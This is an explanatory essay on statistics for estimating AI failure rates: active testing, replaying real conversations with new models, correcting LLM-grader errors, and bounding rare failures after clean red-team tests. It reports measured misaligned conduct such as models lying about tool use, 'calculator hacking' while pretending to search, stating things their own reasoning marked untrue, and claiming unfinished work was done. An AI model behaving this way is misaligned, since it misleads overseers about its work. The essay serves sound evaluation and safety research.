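Scoring is sometimes the most laborious part of a test, for example when an expert has to work out the right answer to each question. Active testing uses another model, the surrogate, to predict which inputs are most worth scoring. In the version described in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025), the tester starts with a pool of *N* inputs and can get right answers for only *M* of them. The surrogate estimates how likely each possible answer is to be right, and the tester uses these estimates to predict how large the target model's error will be on each input. The tester then draws inputs one at a time, without replacement, favouring those with large predicted errors.

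A plain average of the resulting scores would be biased, usually making the model look worse than it is. The correction multiplies the score of the *m*-th input by

*v*ₘ = 1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) × [ 1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*ₘ) − 1 ],

where *q*ₘ is the probability of drawing that input at step *m*. If every remaining input has the same chance, *q*ₘ is 1/(*N* − *m* + 1) and all the weights are 1. With 100 draws from a pool of 1,000, an input that is five times as likely as average to come first gets a weight of 0.28 if it does. One that is five times less likely than average gets 4.6.

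On text-classification tasks with Llama 2 models from 2023, this reduced the estimation error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. The surrogate could be much smaller than the target, with 7 billion parameters against 70 billion. One configuration did poorly on a dataset of film reviews, which Berrada and colleagues traced to many wrong labels. A mislabelled review probably gets a low difficulty estimate from the surrogate and so has a small chance of selection. If the tester draws it, its apparent error is large and is also given a large weight.

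This weakness matters more when models write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, found that versions of the method adapted to written answers did no better than uniform sampling. The surrogate often gave a low selection probability to inputs that were difficult for the target, and those inputs then dominated the estimate. Liu and colleagues instead have the surrogate answer every input ten times, sort the inputs into five strata by how much those answers differ in meaning, and draw uniformly within each stratum. A poor surrogate then makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. On four benchmarks, with GPT-5.4 and Qwen models, their approach cut the mean squared error by up to 28% and reduced the number of labels needed by an average of 22.9%.

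Their cautious allocation rule adds 0.75 to the estimated standard deviation of each stratum. Because that standard deviation can't exceed 0.5, no stratum is sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another. This limits the damage from a bad surrogate, but it would lose most of the gain in the library's case, where the best split samples legal questions at 22 times the rate of the others.

A later comparison by Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, also favours simple designs. They used three sets of human preference judgments and 19 question-answering systems, with automatic scores for every item and human labels for only some. They recommend starting by grouping items with similar automatic scores into strata and sampling each stratum in proportion to its size. One adaptive method beat uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems but beat this proportional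 design for only four. Unequal allocation sometimes reduced the error further and sometimes increased it, because automatic scores could be confident and still disagree with the human labels. Part of the budget can be spent on a pilot to find a good allocation, but when Liu and colleagues reused the pilot labels in the final estimate, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

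These results are consistent with the large gain in the library's case. When the rates in different strata are all between 20% and 80%, the standard deviations are all between 0.4 and 0.5, so unequal allocation can gain little. Failure rates of 5% and 0.01% give standard deviations that differ by a factor of 22. Unequal allocation is worth the risk when the tester has solid evidence, perhaps from last year's traffic, of a difference that large.

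### Inputs that nobody sampled

Weighting cannot correct for inputs that the tester had no chance of drawing. Suppose legal questions make up 1% of the library's traffic but none of its probe set, and the assistant invents a law in 0.01% of its answers to other questions. The overall rate could be anything from 0.0099%, if the assistant never fails on legal questions, to 1.01%, if it always does. More probes of the same kind will not narrow this range, because its width equals the share of traffic missing from the probe set. A tester who knows that share can at least report the range.

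Every test before release has some version of this problem, because the model has no traffic yet. The tester has to use past traffic and hope that people will use the new model in much the same way.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested how well this works. They drew user messages at random from ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each conversation off after the chosen message, and had the new model write the next answer. A grader based on GPT-5 Thinking then checked that answer for 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of disallowed content and nine kinds of misaligned conduct, such as lying about the use of a tool. They used the share of answers that showed each behaviour as the forecast of its rate after release, and later measured the actual rate with the same grader.

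The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its final forecasts after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The other forecasts were retrospective. The method, which the team calls deployment simulation, generates only one new answer per conversation, and the earlier answers still come from the old model. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments.

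The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's difficult prompts cover nine of the behaviours, which gives 27 comparisons between successive models. In 13 of these, the rate in traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). For example, the difficult prompts suggested that GPT-5.4 would help with violent wrongdoing more often than GPT-5.2, but the rate in traffic fell from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 responses. The simulation had forecast 15.9.

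The gap was smaller over all 27 comparisons, with 20 correct against 16. Three of the five large changes that only the simulation predicted concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the difficult extremism prompts, so those prompts could not show a change.

The simulation also predicted the rates themselves fairly well. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. But the correlation is high partly because the behaviours differ greatly in frequency. GPT-5.4 stated things that its own reasoning had marked as untrue in 322 of every 100,000 responses, and produced extremist content in fewer than five. Any forecast that gets these differences roughly right will have a high correlation. The correlation calculated from the published figures for GPT-5.4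 is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

The main statistical test led to the same conclusion. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that occurred. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the previous model's rates on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the tester learns which rates have changed only after release, and the previous model's rates are bound to forecast badly on behaviours chosen because they changed. The simulation also beat forecasts based on the difficult prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047), but the team does not treat that result as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes.

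The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast.

To find out where such errors came from, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any gap beyond chance had to come from the test environment. They then measured the effect of changed traffic by comparing these results with GPT-5.4's answers in GPT-5.2's conversations. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the test generated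 answers with different software from the live service, and has since changed this.

That is encouraging, because software is easier to fix than a wrong guess about future users. But these were successive versions of one product, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. Rates also varied while a single model was in use, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this. The team sampled conversations over long periods and now thinks that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

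A realistic environment is harder to build when the model uses tools. An unreleased model can't safely edit files or send requests on live systems, so a second language model has to imitate the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues simulated about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used a coding agent, then showed a third model pairs of real and simulated sessions and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the imitating model could consult the original session, the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services.

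Real conversations have other advantages over written tests, since they look less like tests to the model and can contain failures that nobody thought to look for. An automated search of the simulated answers would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model was released. The number of conversations still limits what the method can detect. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

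### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers have no access to ChatGPT's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to the release of their chats. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. Predictions based on WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would show less of a given behaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

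In the main study, the grader could read the models' reasoning when it checked for misaligned conduct. Testers with black-box access usually can't see that reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error on these behaviours from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, but the difference could be due to chance.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the WildChat test to five OpenAI models and found a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and actual rates. While 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the actual rates, the errors were much larger for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had only one or two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. A tester could give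 the longer conversations more weight, but WildChat has hardly any long sessions with modern tools.

Public conversations may be more useful for ranking models than for estimating rates. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each response contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, although the inputs were very different. OpenAI's difficult prompts were much worse at predicting changes between successive models, but distinguishing models from different companies and generations is probably easier.

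The agreement does not show that ordinary chats can be used to measure serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts and badly judged refusals. They acknowledge that an OpenAI grader may favour OpenAI's models. Using the company's older o3 model as the grader hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could share that bias.

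## How do the grader's mistakes change the measured rate?

Large tests produce more answers than people can read, so another language model usually grades them. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model grader made labelling posts on Pinterest about 15 times faster and more than ten times cheaper, so the company could measure rule violations daily instead of monthly or quarterly. But model graders make mistakes, and when the behaviour being measured is rare, those mistakes can easily outnumber the real cases.

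### From flags to a rate

A grader's sensitivity (Se) is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity (Sp) is the share of clean answers that it leaves unflagged. The flagged answers are therefore a mixture of real failures and clean answers that the grader got wrong. If *r* is the behaviour rate, the expected flagged rate is

*f* = Se × *r* + (1 − Sp) × (1 − *r*).

Solving for *r* gives

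*r* = (*f* + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails if the grader flags clean answers at the same rate as real failures, because the denominator is then zero and the flags carry no information.

Suppose the hospital library's assistant has improved and now invents a source in 0.1% of its answers, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Of 100,000 answers, 100 are failures, and the grader flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean answers. The flagged rate is therefore 1.09%, almost 11 times the true rate, and about 92% of the flags are false.

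With the exact sensitivity and specificity, the formula turns 1.09% back into 0.1%, but in practice the tester has to estimate both. If people label 1,000 clean answers to measure the specificity, the grader will wrongly flag about ten, give or take three. The standard error of the specificity is then about 0.3 percentage points, three times the rate the tester wants to measure. The corrected rate is 0.44% if the grader flags seven of the 1,000 and −0.24% if it flags 13. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) describes the same two problems in COVID-19 surveys, where the correction often gives negative rates and its usual form treats the accuracy of the test as known.

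Grading more answers doesn't help, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the grader's specificity. People would have to label about 200,000 clean answers to bring the standard error of the corrected rate down to a quarter of the true rate. The tester would get a more precise estimate by skipping the grader and having people label 1,000 random answers, which gives a standard error of 0.10 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for the corrected estimate.

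A grader with fewer false flags reduces the problem, but its specificity must be extremely high. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a violation rate of 0.1%, wrongly flagging 0.1% of clean posts makes about half of all flags false. They therefore choose grading prompts that minimise false flags while keeping sensitivity acceptable. They also treat a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until experts have checked the flagged posts that contribute most to it.

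### Checking flagged and unflagged answers

People can remove the false flags by checking all 1,089 flagged answers. They would find the 90 real failures, or 0.09% of all the answers tested. That is a lower bound on the failure rate, because the grader missed another ten failures among the 98,911 unflagged answers.

To estimate how many failures the grader missed, the tester also has to check a random sample of unflagged answers. The flagged and unflagged answers are two strata, and the tester weights the failure rate in each by its size. Misses are so rare that a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers would contain none of the ten missed failures about 90% of the time. Finding none in 1,000 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.3% among unflagged answers, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.39%. Finding none in 10,000 would lower the limit on the overall rate to 0.12%.

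Without the second sample, a grader that misses defects can make an assistant look better than it is. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an automated check on an assistant that takes food and drink orders. The check flagged none of 100 conversations, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. Reviewing only flagged conversations would have found none of these defects, and no correction can recover a rate from zero flags. In a set of 220 conversations, the grading model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the check responded only to crashes, missing replies and hard-coded rules, so the notes could not trigger a flag.

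### Three ways to use a small set of human labels

Several recent methods combine a large set of answers that only the grader has labelled with a small set that people have labelled too.

In work first posted in November 2025, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval to the 1978 correction. The tester estimates sensitivity from the *m*₁ answers that people labelled as failures and specificity from the *m*₀ that they labelled as clean. Both go into the formula, together with the flagged rate among *n* other answers. The variance of the result is approximately

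[ *f*(1 − *f*)/*n* + (1 − *r*)² Sp(1 − Sp)/*m*₀ + *r*² Se(1 − Se)/*m*₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

The interval is based on this variance, after a small adjustment to each proportion that makes the interval more reliable with few labels. For the library, the specificity term accounts for about 99% of the variance. Lee and colleagues also suggest labelling a small pilot set first to work out how many failures and how many clean answers to label in total.

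The method assumes that the grader is equally accurate on the human-labelled answers and on the rest, but it allows the share of failures to differ between the two sets. In simulations with 200 human labels and a grader that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored grading errors almost never contained it, except at a few true values. On votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals contained the true win rate of each of six models in 95% to 99% of trials.

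But the intervals can be very wide. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tried several methods on votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 1978 correction gave 90% intervals between 76 and 96 points wide, too wide to be useful for estimating a win rate. A tuned form of prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 27 to 30 points with about the right coverage. It starts with the rate among the human-labelled answers and adjusts it by the difference between the grader's flagged rates on those answers and on the answers without human labels. The adjustment is smaller when the grader is worse. But Lee and colleagues show that such methods become biased if the share of failures differs between the two sets. A tester who adds extra failures to the human-labelled set, perhaps because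 the behaviour is rare, would have to reweight them.

Sometimes the tester only needs to know whether the rate is below some limit *L*. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) presents a hypothesis test for this. The tester assumes that the true rate is at least *L* and uses the formula to calculate the flagged rate expected at exactly *L*. The tester then subtracts a margin of 1.645 standard errors, which includes the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity, and certifies the model only if its flagged rate is below the result. The margin is meant to keep the chance of certifying a model whose true rate is *L* or higher to at most 5%.

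Suppose the library has 10,000 graded answers, plus human labels for 1,000 clean answers and 100 failures. For a limit of 2%, the expected flagged rate is 2.78% and the cutoff is 2.20%, so an assistant with a flagged rate of 1.09% passes easily. For a limit of 0.2%, the cutoff is 0.63%, and even a perfect assistant would fail because the grader would wrongly flag about 1% of its answers.

The test assumes that both sets of answers come from the same population. On two collections of online comments and one of chatbot answers, it kept the rate of wrongful certification close to the intended 5%. With an accurate grader, it certified good models more often than a test that used the human labels alone. Tests based on prediction-powered inference usually did better, but none matched a test given the grader's exact error rates. Feng and colleagues call this shortfall the "oracle gap". They describe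 the 5% limit as guaranteed, but their theorem includes an extra error that shrinks only as the numbers of labelled failures and clean answers grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be less precise when failures are rare.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a constrained likelihood method that helps most when human labels are scarce. The method finds the behaviour rate, sensitivity and specificity that make all the observed labels most probable. It considers only values of sensitivity and specificity inside 75% credible intervals based on the human labels. For example, if the grader flagged nine of ten labelled failures, the sensitivity has to lie between about 71% and 94%.

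The true value will sometimes lie outside such a narrow interval, so the method adds a little bias but reduces variance. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, its mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the best unstratified alternatives. The mathematical analysis covers only fixed values for the grader's error rates, not intervals estimated from the same labels. It also shows that rare failures are hard to measure, because at a behaviour rate of 0.1%, a small error in the assumed specificity biases the estimate about 1,000 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity.

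Using a model as a grader may not save any human work. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models judge each other's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. With the 1978 correction, only six of the 56 pairings would have needed fewer human labels than direct human grading for the same precision, and the best would have saved 31%. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with images, none of the 56 would have saved any. Claude Sonnet 5's judgments of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers were correct 84% of the time, yet using them would have required four times as many human labels as human grading alone. GPT-5.5 was right about 80% of the time, so a grader that accepted every answer would also have been correct about 80% of the time. The tuned form of prediction-powered inference limits this kind of loss.

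### When the grader's error rates vary

These corrections can fail if the grader makes more mistakes on some kinds of answers than on others and the mix of answers changes. Suppose the library's grader wrongly flags 0.5% of clean answers that cite English-language papers but 10% of those that cite papers in other languages, because its indexes cover those papers badly. Answers citing papers in other languages make up 5% of the clean answers that people labelled but 10% of next month's. The average rate of false flags then rises from about 0.98% to 1.45%. The correction counts the extra flags as failures, which adds about half a percentage point to a true rate of 0.1%.

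Dobi and colleagues avoid this by drawing the posts for human checking at random from the same sample that the grader labels, so the error rates reflect the mix of posts in that sample. A tester can also apply the correction separately to each kind of answer. Shen and colleagues grouped answers by how confident the grader was, which reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative.

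The grader's error rates may also depend on the model under test. In the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o-mini recognised 74% of Claude Opus 4's losses to Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 44% of its losses to Qwen3-235B. Each figure comes from only about 25 votes, but a gap that large could distort a comparison between models. Grading errors cancel in a before-and-after comparison only if the error rates stay the same.

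Scoring rules can have this problem too. Earlier studies had found that small changes in a prompt's wording could greatly change a model's score. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that the scoring was the cause. They tested seven models on six benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA, GPQA Diamond, NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA), using 12 prompt templates. Four of the models were small open ones (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B), and the others were GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Where a rigid scoring method existed, they compared it with a model grader that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one.

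On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 had a standard deviation of 0.28 across the 12 templates under rigid scoring, which compared the log-probabilities of the answer options instead of grading what the model wrote. Under the model grader, the standard deviation was 0.005. The average correlation between two templates' rankings of the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the model grader on ARC-Challenge, but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond. On MATH it was about 0.96 with either scoring method, because the rule-based scorer already counted equivalent mathematical expressions as equal.

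Much of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore came from scoring rules that missed correct answers more often with some templates than with others. But rewording did change whether some individual answers were right, even though the average score hardly moved. People checked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. They gave all 12 answers the same verdict for 73% of the questions overall and for 52% on GPQA Diamond.

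### Errors in the human labels

People make mistakes too, and the same formula applies to them. If the library's reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the 999 false flags, they will report about 140 failures instead of 90. Mistakes in the unflagged sample matter even more. With 1,000 answers from that group, each failure found stands for about 99, so wrongly marking one answer as a failure roughly doubles the estimated rate. A second reviewer should therefore check every answer the first marks as a failure, which takes little time because there are so few.

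Human error rates also vary with difficulty. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of fault alarms from industrial machinery, found that reviewers wrongly confirmed 58% of the false alarms in a blind test of the hardest cases. It assumed a rate of 5% to 10% for the easier groups. It corrected each group separately, using a range of error rates because nobody knew the exact figures.

If people mislabel the answers used to measure the grader, its estimated sensitivity and specificity describe how well it agrees with those people, not how often it is right. Choi and colleagues show how to correct for this if the human error rates are known and people and the grader make their mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful for invented references, since a plausible title in a real journal could fool both. Dobi and colleagues used the majority verdict of three reviewers as their standard,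 but found that it differs measurably from a single review. A more thorough search can usually determine whether a reference exists. Whether an answer is harmful can't be looked up, so a corrected rate of harmful answers estimates how often a particular group of reviewers would object.

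## What can a test say about failures too rare to appear in it?

Suppose the hospital library sends its assistant 520 questions, drawn independently from staff traffic, and graders who make no mistakes find no invented references. The estimated behaviour rate is zero. But an assistant that invents a reference in one of every 1,000 answers would pass this test 59% of the time, so the true rate could easily be above zero.

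### The upper limit after a clean test

If the behaviour rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence rejects every rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate left solves (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. For 520 probes the limit is 0.57%, or about one answer in 174. Getting the limit below one in a million takes about 3 million probes without a failure.

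Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urge surgeons to remember it when a study reports no complications, and recommend it for studies of more than 30 patients (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995). The limit rises only moderately, to 4.6/*n*, if we require 99% confidence instead of 95%. If the test finds one failure, the 95% limit is 4.7/*n*. If the grader catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

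The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, and using it as an estimate can mislead. Suppose one assistant passes all 520 probes and another fails five of 10,000. Their 95% limits are 0.57% and 0.11%, so the second looks five times better, mainly because its tester sent more probes. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits can backfire when used in later decisions. It recommends describing what is already known with a prior distribution, updating it with the data, and using the whole resulting distribution.

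Predictions about rare failures depend heavily on the choice of prior. Suppose an assistant has given 10,000 clean answers and the library wants to know the chance that the next million will also be clean. A uniform prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, gives 1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of expressing ignorance, gives 10%.

Engineers faced the same problem with safety-critical software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

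Repairing each fault as it appears improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command-and-control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units after 6,380 units of testing to 1,054 after 74,364, so nearly 12 times as much testing made the system less than four times as reliable. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, and many of the rest may almost never show up. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no method available at the time could validate extremely high reliability in complex software.

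### When a clean result is strong evidence

A test that finds no failures is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, published in July 2026, Bandana Kaur measures this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of a result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Multiplying the odds of the first hypothesis against the second before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it.

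Suppose a model is one of two kinds, and the better kind fails half as often as the worse. The table gives the factor by which a test with 520 independent probes shifts the odds between them.

| Failure rate of the worse model | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7, towards the better | 6.8, towards the better |
| 0.5% | 3.7, towards the better | 1.8, towards the better |
| 0.1% | 1.30, towards the better | 1.54, towards the worse |
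| 0.01% | 1.03, towards the better | 1.95, towards the worse |
| 0.001% | 1.003, towards the better | 1.99, towards the worse |

At a rate of 1%, the worse model fails 5.2 times on average in such a test and the better one 2.6 times. No failures is therefore strong evidence for the better model, and even one failure favors it, because one is below both averages. At 0.01%, both models nearly always pass, so a pass is almost no evidence for either. Exactly one failure nearly doubles the odds that the tested model is the worse one, because the worse model is nearly twice as likely to produce that result.

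A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when the worse model would average about 0.69 failures in the test, which for 520 probes means a rate of 0.133%. Below that rate, one failure carries more weight. The threshold is inversely proportional to the number of probes, so a larger test makes a clean result meaningful for rarer failures.

The evidence needed depends on the stakes. If releasing the worse model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the odds start out even, the test has to shift them by a factor of 100 to justify release. That takes 915 clean probes for a failure rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent probes as a practical maximum. For rates below about 0.0014%, a clean test of that size cannot double the odds.

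Kaur then applied these calculations to eight test suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough that a model with a failure rate of 1% would have less than a 5% chance of getting through without a failure. None was large enough to meet the same standard for a failure rate of 0.1%, which takes 2,995 prompts. The suites were also weak at comparing models, with a chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% that ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%.

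This audit concerns the sizes of the suites, and Kaur assumed the failure rates instead of measuring them. The suites also measure different things, such as unnecessary refusals and answers to multiple-choice questions about safety. The arithmetic still applies to any yes-or-no score, and it suggests that public benchmarks can support claims about common failures but not very rare ones.

Tests that better separate safe models from unsafe ones need fewer trials. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert's campaign of attacks succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 probes without a failure, at a failure rate of 0.1%. But if the campaign also broke 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns would raise the odds less than eightfold. Interpreting a failed attack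 therefore requires its success rate on safe models as well as on unsafe ones.

A campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes hundreds of probes, because the attacker chooses each probe based on earlier answers. To learn a campaign's success rates, the tester has to run it against models already known to be unsafe or safe. Kaur notes that developers often build suitable unsafe models but almost never report the results.

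### Correlated trials and changing traffic

Suppose the library's original test, with 200 questions and ten answers to each, had found no failures. If all 2,000 answers were independent draws, the 95% limit would be 0.15%. If the assistant instead always fails on some questions and never on others, the nine extra answers to each question add no information, and the limit is 1.5%.

The clean test cannot show which case is closer to the truth, because the correlation cannot be estimated from scores that are all zero. The tester has to take the correlation from earlier data or, more cautiously, count only the questions. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which *p(x)* varies between questions according to a beta distribution. With a correlation of 0.1 between answers to the same question, the model gives a limit of about 0.21%. Dividing 2,000 by the design effect gives a rougher figure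 of 0.28%.

The limit also holds only for the population from which the tester drew the probes. Extending it to traffic requires an assumption about how the two populations are related. For example, if no kind of input is more than ten times as common in traffic as in the probe set, the limit for traffic is ten times the limit for the test, or 5.7% after 520 clean probes.

Such assumptions need evidence. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user messages. On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the users' messages, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

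Changes to the system also weaken old results. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures gives confidence in the repaired program. A model update can likewise introduce new faults, so a clean record from before the update doesn't give the same confidence in the updated model.

For agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, the limit also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a 2024 test of whether two Gemini models could complete a dangerous four-step task. The testers started each model ten times from a prepared state at the start of each step, and all 40 runs of each model failed.

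The reanalysis calculates how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make in deployment before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. Based on one model's 40 failures, the number is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, so that it has to succeed four times in a row. A more exact computation raises this to 185. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the same 40 failures give a limit of only ten attempts.

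Both figures assume that success at a step is never more likely than it was in the test, whatever happened in earlier attempts. Suppose some hidden cause, perhaps a flaw in the surrounding software, lets the agent succeed at every step in some campaigns and at none in others. Testing the steps separately would not reveal this pattern. Forty failures from separate campaigns would then only limit the share of successful campaigns to 8.8%, and each of those could finish the task in four attempts.

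### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

A pass-or-fail score treats an input with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failure like one with a one-in-a-billion chance, as long as neither happens to fail. Jones and colleagues instead use the elicitation probabilities themselves to forecast failures in a deployment much larger than the test. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate *p(x)* for every input in the test, from log-probabilities or from many repeated answers.
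2. Convert each estimate to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p(x)*), which rises with *p(x)*.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share *S* of test inputs that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln *S* = *a*ψ + *b*.
4. Extend the line to the share 1/*n*. Writing *Q* for the score there, −ln *n* = *aQ* + *b*, so *Q* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*. The forecast probability is exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

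The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. For a broad class of distributions, the maximum of many draws approaches a Gumbel distribution. In the upper tail of that distribution, ln *S* falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this form here but do not prove it. Taking the logarithm twice also keeps every forecast below 1.

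Suppose that in a test of 1,000 inputs, the top 1-in-100 input has *p* = 10⁻⁶ and the top 1-in-1,000 input has 10⁻⁴. The values of −ln *p* are 13.8 and 9.2, so making the input ten times rarer multiplies −ln *p* by two thirds. Two more such steps bring it to 4.09, so the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 input is *p* = 1.7%. (The paper's printed formula for *Q* subtracts *b* where the line before it requires adding it, and would give 99.6% in this case.)

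A small error in the highest scores can change the forecast a lot. If the top 1-in-1,000 input had a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would fall from 1.7% to 0.13%. If it were 5 × 10⁻⁴, the forecast would rise to 10%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four Anthropic models. In most of the experiments, the behaviour was producing one specific harmful sentence, whose probability they could compute from log-probabilities.

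Forecasts from the line through the ten highest scores were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, a minority must have been very far off. A baseline that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

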